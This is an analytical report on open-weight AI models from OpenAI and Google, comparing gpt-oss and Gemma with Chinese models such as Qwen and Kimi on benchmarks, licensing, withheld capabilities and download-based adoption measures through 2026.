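GPT-5 made the comparison out of date within two days. In mathematics it was only slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025 without tools, against 92.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The gap was much larger in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%. On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, GPT-5 scored 88% and gpt-oss-120b scored 44.4%.

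Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published the day after the release, compared gpt-oss with Chinese models. On its index, gpt-oss-120b scored 58, the highest score of any American open-weight model, and the smaller gpt-oss model scored 48. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 59 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 64. Artificial Analysis also placed gpt-oss-120b behind o4-mini, although OpenAI had claimed near-parity on core reasoning tests.

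Qwen3 235B has twice as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and R1 has more still. Artificial Analysis judged gpt-oss-120b the best model that could run on a single H100, and gpt-oss-20b the best for a consumer graphics card, according to the passage that Willison quoted. OpenAI therefore had the best model for developers with one chip, but not for those with many. Willison told Axios that he hadn't expected models of this size to do so well.

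gpt-oss-120b did less well on tests of longer, more practical work. On Tau-Bench Retail, in which a model handles customer-service requests by calling a shop's software, it scored 67.8%. The larger GLM-4.5, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, scored 79.7%, according to figures collected by the hosting company Clarifai. On CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce the findings of published papers from their code, gpt-oss-120b's best result was 11%, according to Princeton University's page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*.

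Factual knowledge is gpt-oss's weakest point. Outlook Business reported a 49% hallucination rate at launch on PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of questions about people. *GPT OSS 120B*, by the independent tester Vals AI, ranks the model 13th of 88 on AIME, a math test, but 55th of 89 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and 35th of 37 on questions about case law. Newer models have pushed it down all of these lists, so the difference between subjects is more informative than any single rank.

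OpenAI trained the models to search the web, which helps a good deal with missing facts. In its demonstration, gpt-oss-120b made 28 browsing calls in a row to find out how many experts its own architecture has. But the customers OpenAI had in mind include hospitals, factories and others that want to run a model on their own machines, sometimes with no internet connection. Those working offline would have to supply the facts from their own documents or do without.

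gpt-oss also performs unevenly across languages. OpenAI trained the models on mostly English text. In its own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on a multiple-choice test in English, 85.9% on the Spanish translation and 83.6% on the Chinese. It scored 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba, compared with 86.0% and 78.0% for o3. The smaller model, which a school or clinic could run on a laptop, fell from 85.3% in English to 50.1% in Yoruba, where guessing would earn 25%. OpenAI presented the models as a way to lower barriers for emerging markets, but they are a poor fit for speakers of Swahili and Yoruba.

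### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI described the training data only briefly, as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, ending in June 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* reports that the company declined to say what the data contained or how the training differed from that of its closed models. Keeping the data secret helps protect OpenAI's paid business, because knowing which texts a leading company selects, and in what proportions, would help a competitor train its next model. The released weights give a competitor only a model as good as gpt-oss. OpenAI also had a legal reason for secrecy, since the New York Times and other publishers were already suing it over its use of their work.

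OpenAI filtered material on hazardous biology and other weapons-related subjects out of the training data, using the same filters it had used for GPT-4o. This matters for misuse because a fine-tuner can train away a refusal fairly easily, but has to find missing knowledge elsewhere.

OpenAI also kept back the base models, the versions before post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to reason at length or to refuse requests. Developers who want to build their own assistant often prefer to start from a base model because they don't have to undo someone else's choices. Without the base models, a rival lab can't add its own post-training to OpenAI's expensive pretraining, and anyone who wants to misuse gpt-oss has to remove the refusals first. Removing them takes modest skill, so I think the protection against misuse is slight. The restriction probably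 put off some of the researchers OpenAI wanted to attract.

Neither model accepts images, audio or video, which most of OpenAI's paid models could handle at the time. This is the most obvious way the release protects sales of the paid models. An insurer that wants to process photographs of damaged cars still has to pay, and OpenAI's announcement recommended its API for those features. The free models can also bring in business, because developers can set them to pass requests they can't handle to a closed model in the cloud, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models*. Leaving out images does little to prevent misuse, since the dangers OpenAI tested for, in biology and hacking, depend mostly on text.

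Finally, OpenAI held back its strongest capability. Rao had predicted in the spring that it would choose a model that was big but not too big, because it couldn't risk competing with its own products. OpenAI seems to have been equally careful to protect its methods. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that it had used only publicly known components in the architecture, so the weights would reveal no trade secrets. The model card describes the routing mechanism, which is standard, although Goldman reported that the company had kept it secret.

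Even so, for two days OpenAI had little protection against gpt-oss drawing customers away from o4-mini. David Brown, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, told Axios that gpt-oss was very similar to o4-mini and that he expected it to offer twice the performance for the price. Amazon had never been able to sell OpenAI's models before. Customers paying for o4-mini had good reason to switch until GPT-5 gave them a better paid model. If OpenAI had kept to its original June date, the free model would have competed with o4-mini, then its current small reasoning model, for two months. The timing suited OpenAI, but nothing shows that it scheduled the two launches together for this reason, and it attributed the delay to research and safety.

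Holding back capability also limits misuse. Before the release, OpenAI tested the risk of misuse by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b for harm, as an attacker might, and concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high risk.

### gpt-oss since 2025

OpenAI refused to commit to a schedule for further open models, and it seems not to have released a general-purpose successor. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of moderation models fine-tuned from the originals to classify content under a written policy. In the spring of 2026 users of its developer forum were still asking for a second generation, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. The list of releases on OpenAI's website includes no open-weight model between 9 July and 4 November 2026. OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b in August to measure the speed of its own new chip, in *Jalapeño’s first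 results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

gpt-oss-120b has fallen behind newer models. Artificial Analysis has revised its index since 2025, so the model's old score of 58 is not comparable with later ones. On the scale used in spring 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored 33, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the rankings. The best open-weight models then scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best closed model of April 2025 scored 35 on the same scale, so by spring 2026 gpt-oss-120b was roughly a year behind the closed leaders. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's best model must now be well over the 27 points of that spring.

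gpt-oss-120b has held up better against models of its own size. Qwen3.5-122B, which is almost exactly as large, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super both have 36 points in the same ranking. Most of the 21-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and the best open models therefore reflects the size of the newer leaders, which have a trillion parameters or more.

William Falcon, who runs the developer platform Lightning AI, told Goldman in August 2025 that he would expect OpenAI to respond if its open model began to lag meaningfully. It has lagged, and OpenAI has apparently not responded. Perhaps the company lost interest in open models, decided that another release wasn't worth the risk, or now has more paid business to lose by responding. A new open model would have to draw people away from rivals' free models while still leaving them a reason to pay for OpenAI's better ones. In September 2026 the best open-weight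 model trailed the closed leader by only three points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so a free model that matched it would be nearly as good as anything OpenAI sold. OpenAI would have much more room to release a model that runs on a single chip, since the best of those were still 23 points below the top.

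## Gemma: how Google's open models changed from 2024 to 2026

Google released four generations of Gemma models between February 2024 and April 2026, while OpenAI has released one generation of general-purpose open-weight models since GPT-2. Between the first and fourth generations, Google replaced its own restrictive licence with Apache 2.0 and added support for images, audio and long documents. The models' maximum size has barely increased since mid-2024.

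Musk's lawsuit made public what OpenAI's leaders wrote to one another about free models. The nearest equivalent for Google is a memo that leaked nine months before the first Gemma model was released.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted the memo on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). Someone then put it on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023).

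In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were so busy watching each other that they had overlooked a third competitor, the hobbyists and researchers who were improving Meta's leaked Llama. Many of them used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. The developer trains a set of adjustments to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves, and this set can be up to several thousand times smaller. Sernau estimated that such an update cost about $100 and took less than a day to train. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

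He concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to put more effort into models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and to publish the weights of some small ones. He expected Google to lose some control over those models but gain more from owning the platform others build on, as it had with Chrome and Android.

Google published two small Gemma models ten months after the memo, but no published document connects the memo to the decision to release them. The memo was not company policy. A Google spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic but called it the opinion of one senior employee, according to Lifeboat's *Leaked Google engineer memo warns that Big Tech could lose AI race* (2023). Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, and so did the other researchers they asked. Sernau had argued that giant models were slowing Google down,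 but the company spent the rest of 2023 building Gemini, a family of large closed models. The memo does show that the fear of free models existed inside Google, and thousands of employees thought it worth passing on.

Some of Sernau's forecasts have turned out to be wrong. The open-weight models that now come closest to the leading models are very large and cost far more than $100 to train.

### Four generations

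| Generation | Release | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Context length, in tokens | Related closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2, 7 | 8,000 | Gemini, no generation named |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 9, 27 (2 added in July) | 8,000 | Gemini, no generation named |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 128,000 (32,000 for the smallest) | Gemini 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 2.3, 4.5, 26, 31 (12 added in June) | 128,000 for the two smallest, 256,000 for the rest | Gemini 3 |

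Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about a dozen pages in Gemma 1 to two novels in the larger Gemma 4 models.

Google describes every generation of Gemma in nearly the same words, as built from the "same research and technology" as Gemini. This means the models share methods but not weights, and Google's 2024 launch announcement, *Gemma*, mentions only shared technical and infrastructure components. Still, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each drew on a recent Gemini generation, and Google does not simply publish its retired models the way xAI did with Grok 2.5.

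With Gemma 3, Google began to advertise performance for a given amount of hardware. It called the largest version the world's best model for a single chip and reported that it beat Llama-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers (9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as 'world's best single-accelerator model'* (2025)). OpenAI avoided such comparisons with Chinese models when it launched gpt-oss five months later.

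Google also publishes specialised versions, such as MedGemma for medicine. Since April 2026 it has added *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which turns text and other media into numbers that a search engine can compare, and CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs. According to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026), CellGemma came out in December 2026 and is a version of Gemma 4, so Gemma 4 was still the current generation then.

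### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

The first three generations came with a licence that Google wrote itself. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* charged nothing and, unlike the Llama licence, set no limit on the size of the user's business. The restrictions concerned what people did with the models:

- Users had to obey a separate list of prohibited uses, which Google could change.
- Anyone who passed on Gemma or a modified version, or offered it as an online service, had to write the same prohibitions into their own customers' contracts.
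- The terms also covered any model that someone trained on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma.
- Google reserved the right to restrict uses that it reasonably believed broke the terms, "remotely or otherwise".
- If Google ended the agreement because of a breach, the user had to delete every copy, including modified versions.

A small company that fine-tunes Gemma 3 to rank job applications and sells the tool to 50 employers would have to put Google's prohibitions into 50 contracts. It would also have to decide whether the tool is allowed at all. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* lists automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being and gives employment as an example. But the item appears under a heading about content intended to mislead, so an honest tool may be exempt, though a lawyer would have to guess. If Google later rewrites the list, the tool may no longer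 be allowed, and the company could have to delete its own fine-tuned model.

A company using an Apache-licensed model from Qwen or from Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, has only a few formalities to follow. According to VentureBeat, Google's terms pushed many companies towards Qwen and Mistral because legal review took time and compliance teams kept finding doubtful cases.

VentureBeat gives no figures, and the licence was probably not the main obstacle to Gemma's adoption. Meta's Llama had a custom licence too, yet by the spring of 2025 people had downloaded it about eight times as often as Gemma, according to aggregoctt's *Google's Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads*. According to Nathan Lambert's *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (Interconnects, 2026), the software tools for running earlier Gemma models were also unreliable, and the models performed worse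 than others after fine-tuning. Meanwhile engineers had grown used to Qwen and built many research methods around it. Lambert nonetheless expected the new licence to increase adoption "massively", since mid-sized and large companies are slower to take up a model that needs legal approval.

Gemma 4's switch to Apache 2.0 removed every restriction listed above. Users must still obey the law, but Google can't add prohibitions later, and anyone may train another model on Gemma 4's outputs. Gemma 3 is still under the old terms, so the company with the hiring tool would have to rebuild it on Gemma 4 to avoid them.

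Google gave up little protection against misuse. It had no practical way to switch off a copy on someone's own computer, and a fraudster would have ignored the terms. But it did lose a way to pressure hosting companies and other visible businesses.

Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, explained the change with "You gave us feedback, and we listened". *Expanding the Gemmaverse with Apache 2.0* (2026), a post on Google's open-source blog, said developers could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", a fair description of Google's earlier terms.

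### What Gemma 4 can do

Google launched Gemma 4 in four sizes and added a fifth, with 12 billion parameters, on 3 June 2026. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) described the new model as one for laptops. The table shows all five, with figures from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Memory is the space the compressed weights take up. GPQA Diamond is the test of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench Hard tests whether a model can complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer. Both scores are percentages.

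| Model | Parameters used per token | Memory | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion | 0.8 GB | 43.4 | 3 |
| E4B | 4.5 billion | 2.3 GB | 58.6 | 8 |
| 12B | 12 billion | 7.65 GB | 78.8 | 18 |
| 26B A4B | 3.8 billion | 16.2 GB | 82.3 | 14 |
| 31B | 31 billion | 19.2 GB | 84.3 | 36 |

E2B and E4B are for phones and tiny computers such as the Raspberry Pi. The "E" stands for "effective", because E2B actually has about 5 billion parameters. More than half of them are in tables, one for each layer, that hold a small entry for every token (a word or word part) in the vocabulary. For each token, a layer only looks up one entry in its table, which takes very little computation.

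The 26B A4B model is a mixture of experts, like gpt-oss. It has 128 experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that always runs. The 31B model is dense, meaning it uses all of its parameters for every token. It is slower but scores higher, and Google recommends it as the starting point for fine-tuning.

Long documents are a problem for small machines because a model stores data about all the text it has processed, called the key-value cache, in memory. In the larger Gemma 4 models, five of every six layers attend to only a short stretch of recent text, and the sixth attends to all of it. For a 32,000-token text, the 31B model's cache takes up only 1.1 gigabytes.

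Google itself compares against Gemma 3 27B, which scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond. E2B scores slightly higher with a tenth of the parameters. Part of this improvement comes from a mode Gemma 3 lacked, in which the model reasons before it answers.

Gemma 4 performs about as well as Qwen models of similar size. Artificial Analysis measured 85.7% for Gemma 4 31B on GPQA Diamond and 85.8% for Qwen3.5 27B (The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* (2026)), a difference of less than one question on the 198-question test. Gemma used about 1.2 million tokens to complete the test and Qwen about 1.5 million. Because Gemma uses slightly more parameters per token, its total computation was only roughly 8% lower.

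Gemma 31B probably needs far more computation than Qwen3.5 35B A3B, although The Decoder inferred the opposite. The Qwen model generated 1.6 million tokens, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

Google's own mixture of experts compares less well, scoring 79.2% against 80.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, a model about a third of its size. But it uses less than half as many parameters per token, so it should run faster on a machine with enough memory. Both beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 76.2% but was eight months older than Gemma 4.

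Gemma 4 looks strongest in human votes. At launch, the 31B model ranked third among open models on Arena, the renamed LMArena. On 19 June 2026 it had 1451 points, level with the 1444 of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B, a model almost 13 times as large. By then seven open models ranked above it, all Chinese and all with at least 744 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the whole list with 1508. A 57-point lead means that voters would prefer Fable 5's answer to Gemma's about 58% of the time.

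Such votes overrate small models because people mostly judge single answers to everyday questions. Tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard require many correct steps in a row, and Gemma 4 31B failed almost two thirds of them.

### A ceiling of 31 billion parameters

The largest Gemma had 27 billion parameters in June 2024 and has 31 billion now. In the same period, the largest Chinese open-weight models passed a trillion. The July 2026 technical report says the family serves "on-device hardware", and Gemma's limited size suits that purpose. Uncompressed, the 31B model takes up 64 gigabytes and runs on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to 19.2 gigabytes, it runs on a high-end graphics card in a home computer. A model twice as large would need heavier compression to fit on either.

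The ceiling also protects Gemini's revenue. Customers who want an AI agent to work on their software for hours will not choose Gemma, which fails most hard command-line tasks, so Google can still charge them for a Gemini model. Gemma does take some business from the small Gemini models that Google sells for simpler jobs, such as extracting dates from invoices, because companies can use Gemma for free. But free Qwen models had already pushed down prices for those jobs, so Google has little profit left to lose there.

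Google may have considered a larger Gemma 4 model. In April 2026, Interconnects mentioned a rumoured, unreleased mixture of experts with more than 100 billion parameters, and VentureBeat reported hints of further sizes. By July, Google had added only the 12B model. The larger model may have been too close to something Google sells, may have been disappointing, or may never have existed.

OpenAI did release a model of that size, gpt-oss-120b. It has almost four times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, but OpenAI published it already compressed, so the two take up nearly the same space on a server, 65 and 64 gigabytes. gpt-oss-120b uses about a sixth as many parameters per token, which makes it much cheaper to run for a hosting company with thousands of customers. Gemma 31B, unlike gpt-oss-120b, can be compressed enough to fit on a home computer. The closest match between the families is among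 the smaller models, where Gemma 26B A4B and gpt-oss-20b need similar amounts of memory and computation. OpenAI has nothing comparable to E2B for phones.

The two companies also protected their paid models differently. OpenAI published a larger model but limited it to text and withheld the base version. Google kept its models small, but all of them accept images, three of the five accept sound, and the base versions are public. Google's models are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to process photographs or train an assistant from a base model, though OpenAI's may be better for running a cheap reasoning model on a busy website.

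Google's choice suits its business. It makes Android, and a model that runs on a phone is worth more to it than to OpenAI.

### How defensive is Gemma?

Google's executives describe Gemma without mentioning competitors. Clément Farabet and Olivier Lacombe of Google DeepMind wrote in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) that the goal was to "empower developers to build responsible, innovative AI applications anywhere". Google says the open models "complement" Gemini.

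Outsiders mostly saw Gemma as a response to rivals. Several publications treated the first Gemma as an answer to Meta, according to Surf Wiki, and The Decoder's *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family* called Gemma Google's "foot in the door" in the open-source market. Willison (2026) instead saw Gemma 4 as further evidence that small, useful models had become one of the most active areas of research.

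Gemma clearly meets two conditions for a counter-release. Google sells better closed models, and rivals' free models already led the field when Gemma models came out, Llama in 2024 and Qwen in 2026. Google's purpose is harder to establish because it has several reasons to publish open models that have nothing to do with rivals.

Cloud revenue is one reason Google makes open models. The first Gemma announcement offered $300 in credits to new Google Cloud customers and up to $500,000 to researchers, and the Gemma 4 announcement ended by describing Google Cloud services that can run the model. Google also rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, supported Gemma 4 on TPUs from the first day, and a Google team called this a first. But Google's cloud business, like Nvidia's chip business, benefits from good free models no matter who makes them, so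 cloud revenue only partly explains why Google makes its own.

Android explains more of Google's interest in releasing Gemma. Google puts a small closed model, Gemini Nano, on phones, and it invites developers to build with Gemma 4's two smallest versions now so that their apps will work with the next Gemini Nano. An Alibaba model could hardly serve that purpose. Gus Martins, who works with developers at Google, pointed out that the company's count of a billion Gemma downloads leaves out Android and Chrome integrations (TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*). In these products, Gemma is a component of something Google already controls. The open-source blog post places Gemma in the tradition of Android and Kubernetes, Google's free software for managing cloud servers, both of which support businesses that make money.

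Google would probably have published small models for phones even if Llama and Qwen had not existed. It is less certain that Google would have published a 27- or 31-billion-parameter model, since few phones could run one. Models of those sizes compete directly with Qwen for researchers and companies that fine-tune models, so the defensive explanation is most convincing for these larger models.

The defensive explanation is also convincing for the licence. Google kept its own terms for two years and dropped them once most strong open-weight models came with fewer restrictions. Chinese laboratories had set that standard, and Interconnects describes American companies as following it. If developers had lacked good alternatives, Google would have had little reason to give up its control. Google may also have seen an opportunity. VentureBeat noted that Alibaba was keeping some of its newest Qwen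 models closed at the time, which gave Google a chance to win developers who wanted an open successor.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google in August as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. By the logic of the spoiler strategy, Google therefore had more reason than OpenAI to release a large open model. It didn't, which suggests that it still valued Gemini's sales more than a bigger share of the open market, or that it really does want Gemma mainly for small machines.

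Google's other reasons for publishing open models may also explain why it kept releasing them after OpenAI stopped. It still needs a model for phones, however good Kimi and Qwen become.

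## How much use the American releases won

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 37.8 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b by 23 May 2026, but a single small Qwen model had 206.8 million by the same date. Google's own count of Gemma downloads has passed a billion. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because they can come from a hospital adopting a model or a test script repeatedly fetching it.

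### Four measures and their flaws

Most open-weight models appear on the website Hugging Face, which counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Many software teams test their code automatically, and each test may download a small model again. This probably explains much of the traffic to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 but only 5,156 likes, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Download counts can also understate use, since a bank that downloads gpt-oss once and runs it for 20,000 employees adds only one to the count.

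Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people build on a model, because publishing one takes more effort. But many derivatives only convert a model to another file format. Hugging Face found 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them. Companies also tend to keep their own fine-tuned models private, so the most valuable derivatives may never be published.

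Marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to many models and count the tokens. These counts come closer to measuring real use, but they cover only marketplace customers and leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines. Shares also change sharply. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January.

Surveys include people the other measures miss. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling rather than weak models. A survey like this counts a weekend experiment the same as a product with a million users, and these figures don't separate Chinese models from American ones.

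### The crossing in summer 2025

Lambert and Brand used all of these measures except surveys. They followed about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and search models like all-MiniLM, and assigned each to the country or region where its developer is headquartered. Hugging Face gave them monthly histories for the leading developers up to July 2025. After that, they recorded the totals themselves every day.

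European models led in downloads at first, thanks to Mistral, and then American models did, thanks to Meta's Llama 3. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, about a week before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Their lead grew from 23 million downloads at the start of August to 428 million by March 2026, when Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. American downloads still quadrupled in the year to March 2026, while Chinese downloads grew almost twelvefold.

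The other measures moved the same way. Chinese models were the base of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Among open models on OpenRouter, their share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months, while Meta's fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Each measure has its own flaws, but all of them would have to be biased in the same direction for the Chinese lead to be false.

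*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) offers a partly independent check, as it also used Hugging Face data but covered 851,000 models of every kind. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, it found that Chinese models took 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American models 15.8%. The Chinese lead is much smaller here, partly because the period ends just as the lead began to widen. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. It also noted that about half of all downloads go to models from individuals or groups with no clear country, so shares depend heavily on whether one counts those.

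By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Llama, still second among all model families, had 476 million.

### A score that allows for size

Raw counts favour small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. By Lambert and Brand's estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. They therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

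$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in its size class *b* had at the same age. A score above 1 means that model *m* is ahead of the tenth-ranked model. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one very popular model can pull the average far above a typical model's downloads.

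gpt-oss-120b, for example, had 429,000 downloads after seven days. Its class runs from 100 to 250 billion parameters, and the target for that class at seven days was about 22,400, so its score was 429,000 / 22,400, or about 19.2.

| Model | Score at 7 days | At 14 days | At 60 days | Downloads at 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 6.5 million |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 17.0 | 19.4 | 11.0 | 5.2 million |
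| Qwen3.5-122B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 million |

Lambert and Brand summarise the two American models' scores as roughly 17 to 20. That range fits gpt-oss-120b, which still scored 20.3 after six months, but it is too high for Nemotron, which had dropped to 11 after two months.

The scores are also high partly because gpt-oss-120b had weak competition in its size class. In May 2026 the second to fifth most downloaded models between 100 and 250 billion parameters were all Mistral models from 2024, none with more than 6.1 million downloads. Chinese laboratories mostly build larger models, and most popular small models are far below this range. The seven-day target was about 61,000 for models above 250 billion parameters and 79,000 for those between 10 and 50 billion. gpt-oss-120b would have scored about 7 and 5.5 against those targets, respectively.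 The smaller class is arguably the fairer comparison, because OpenAI's compression lets gpt-oss-120b run on the same single chip as an uncompressed 31-billion-parameter model.

A score of 5.5 is still very good, and gpt-oss-20b was the most downloaded model in the crowded class between 10 and 50 billion parameters. It had 68.3 million downloads, compared with 37.6 million for the runner-up, Qwen2.5-14B.

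This did little for the overall American share, because models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The two gpt-oss models together had 106 million downloads by May, about half the small Qwen model's 206.8 million. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew as many downloads as the catalogues of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Three of those six companies are Chinese, so being Chinese was not enough to win downloads.

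### Figures since the spring

In its second report, published on 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models so far that year, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Google's figure covers all its models, so Gemma's is lower. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, including those from other sites such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT describes this as a cumulative total, but Fortune (2026) describes it as the total for six months.

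Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, about 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had, and gained 180 to 210 more each day. Google came second with 82,506, in the passage Constellation Research quotes. Google looks much stronger here than in Lambert and Brand's data, where it had roughly 10% of new derivatives up to March. Lambert and Brand excluded bare conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and Gemma 4 came out after their data ended, so either difference could explain the gap. In its post announcing the report, Hugging Face (2026) also ranked Gemma second to Qwen for running models locally.

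The latest download shares come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article on a site that AI models write and run. The article credits each download of a modified copy to the developer of the original. Counted this way, Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads rose from 29% in September 2025 to 51% in September 2026. Meta's share fell to 4.6%, mainly because total downloads grew 2.8-fold while Meta's fell 19%.

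On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had ranked first in weekly requests for 51 weeks. This ranking includes closed models, so American companies' paid models were losing OpenRouter traffic too.

### What Harvey wanted

Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to law firms, had for years sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a model it made by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that Harvey designed Tenet to displace OpenAI's models in its product.

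Harvey trained K3 on about 1,750 practice assignments. In each one, the model received a folder of client documents and a short request like one a senior lawyer might write. It searched the folder, drafted the work and saved it. An earlier Kimi model then graded the result against a checklist that lawyers had written. The training rewarded good work and lower token use. Harvey used LoRA, the method hobbyists had used on Llama for about $100, but on a model this large it took about 150 data-centre chips and two months. Moonshot had published K3's weights only 24 days before the announcement, so Harvey either received them early or counted earlier work.

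A model passes a task on Harvey's own benchmark only if it meets every item on the checklist. Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks and the original K3 passed 10.8%, according to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports in *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* that each attempted task cost $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with K3. That works out to about $30 per passed task with Tenet and $52 with K3.

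Harvey could not have changed a closed model's weights this freely, and no American open-weight model seems to have been as strong a starting point. Moonshot's own site, Kimi, reports that K3 passed 26.7% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% when Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark with a different setup. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are weakest at this kind of long, many-step work. Harvey saw similar improvements when it trained Nvidia's Nemotron, an American model, so it presumably chose K3 because K3 was better to begin with.

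Harvey's other choices are harder to explain by quality alone. It used GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, to review documents for company mergers. It used Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the size of Gemma 4 31B, for a tool that learns a law firm's past cases. Gemma roughly matched the previous Qwen of that size, so an American alternative existed. Harvey and its partner Engram may have wanted the newer model, or the model family whose behavior researchers know best.

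Harvey is a single company with unusual technical resources, and it wrote the benchmark itself. But other businesses seem to be moving the same way. Nolan (2026) found in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that more companies were warming to Chinese models as the gap between those models and closed American ones narrowed.

### Why the overall share stayed Chinese

The simplest explanation is that Chinese open models are better. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls this the primary factor, and the best Chinese model has outscored the best American open model since late 2024. Quality explains Harvey's choice and much of the traffic on OpenRouter, where switching to a better model is easy. It can't explain most downloads, because few downloads are of the best models. Models above 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads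 in Hugging Face's history, and those below 1 billion for 83%.

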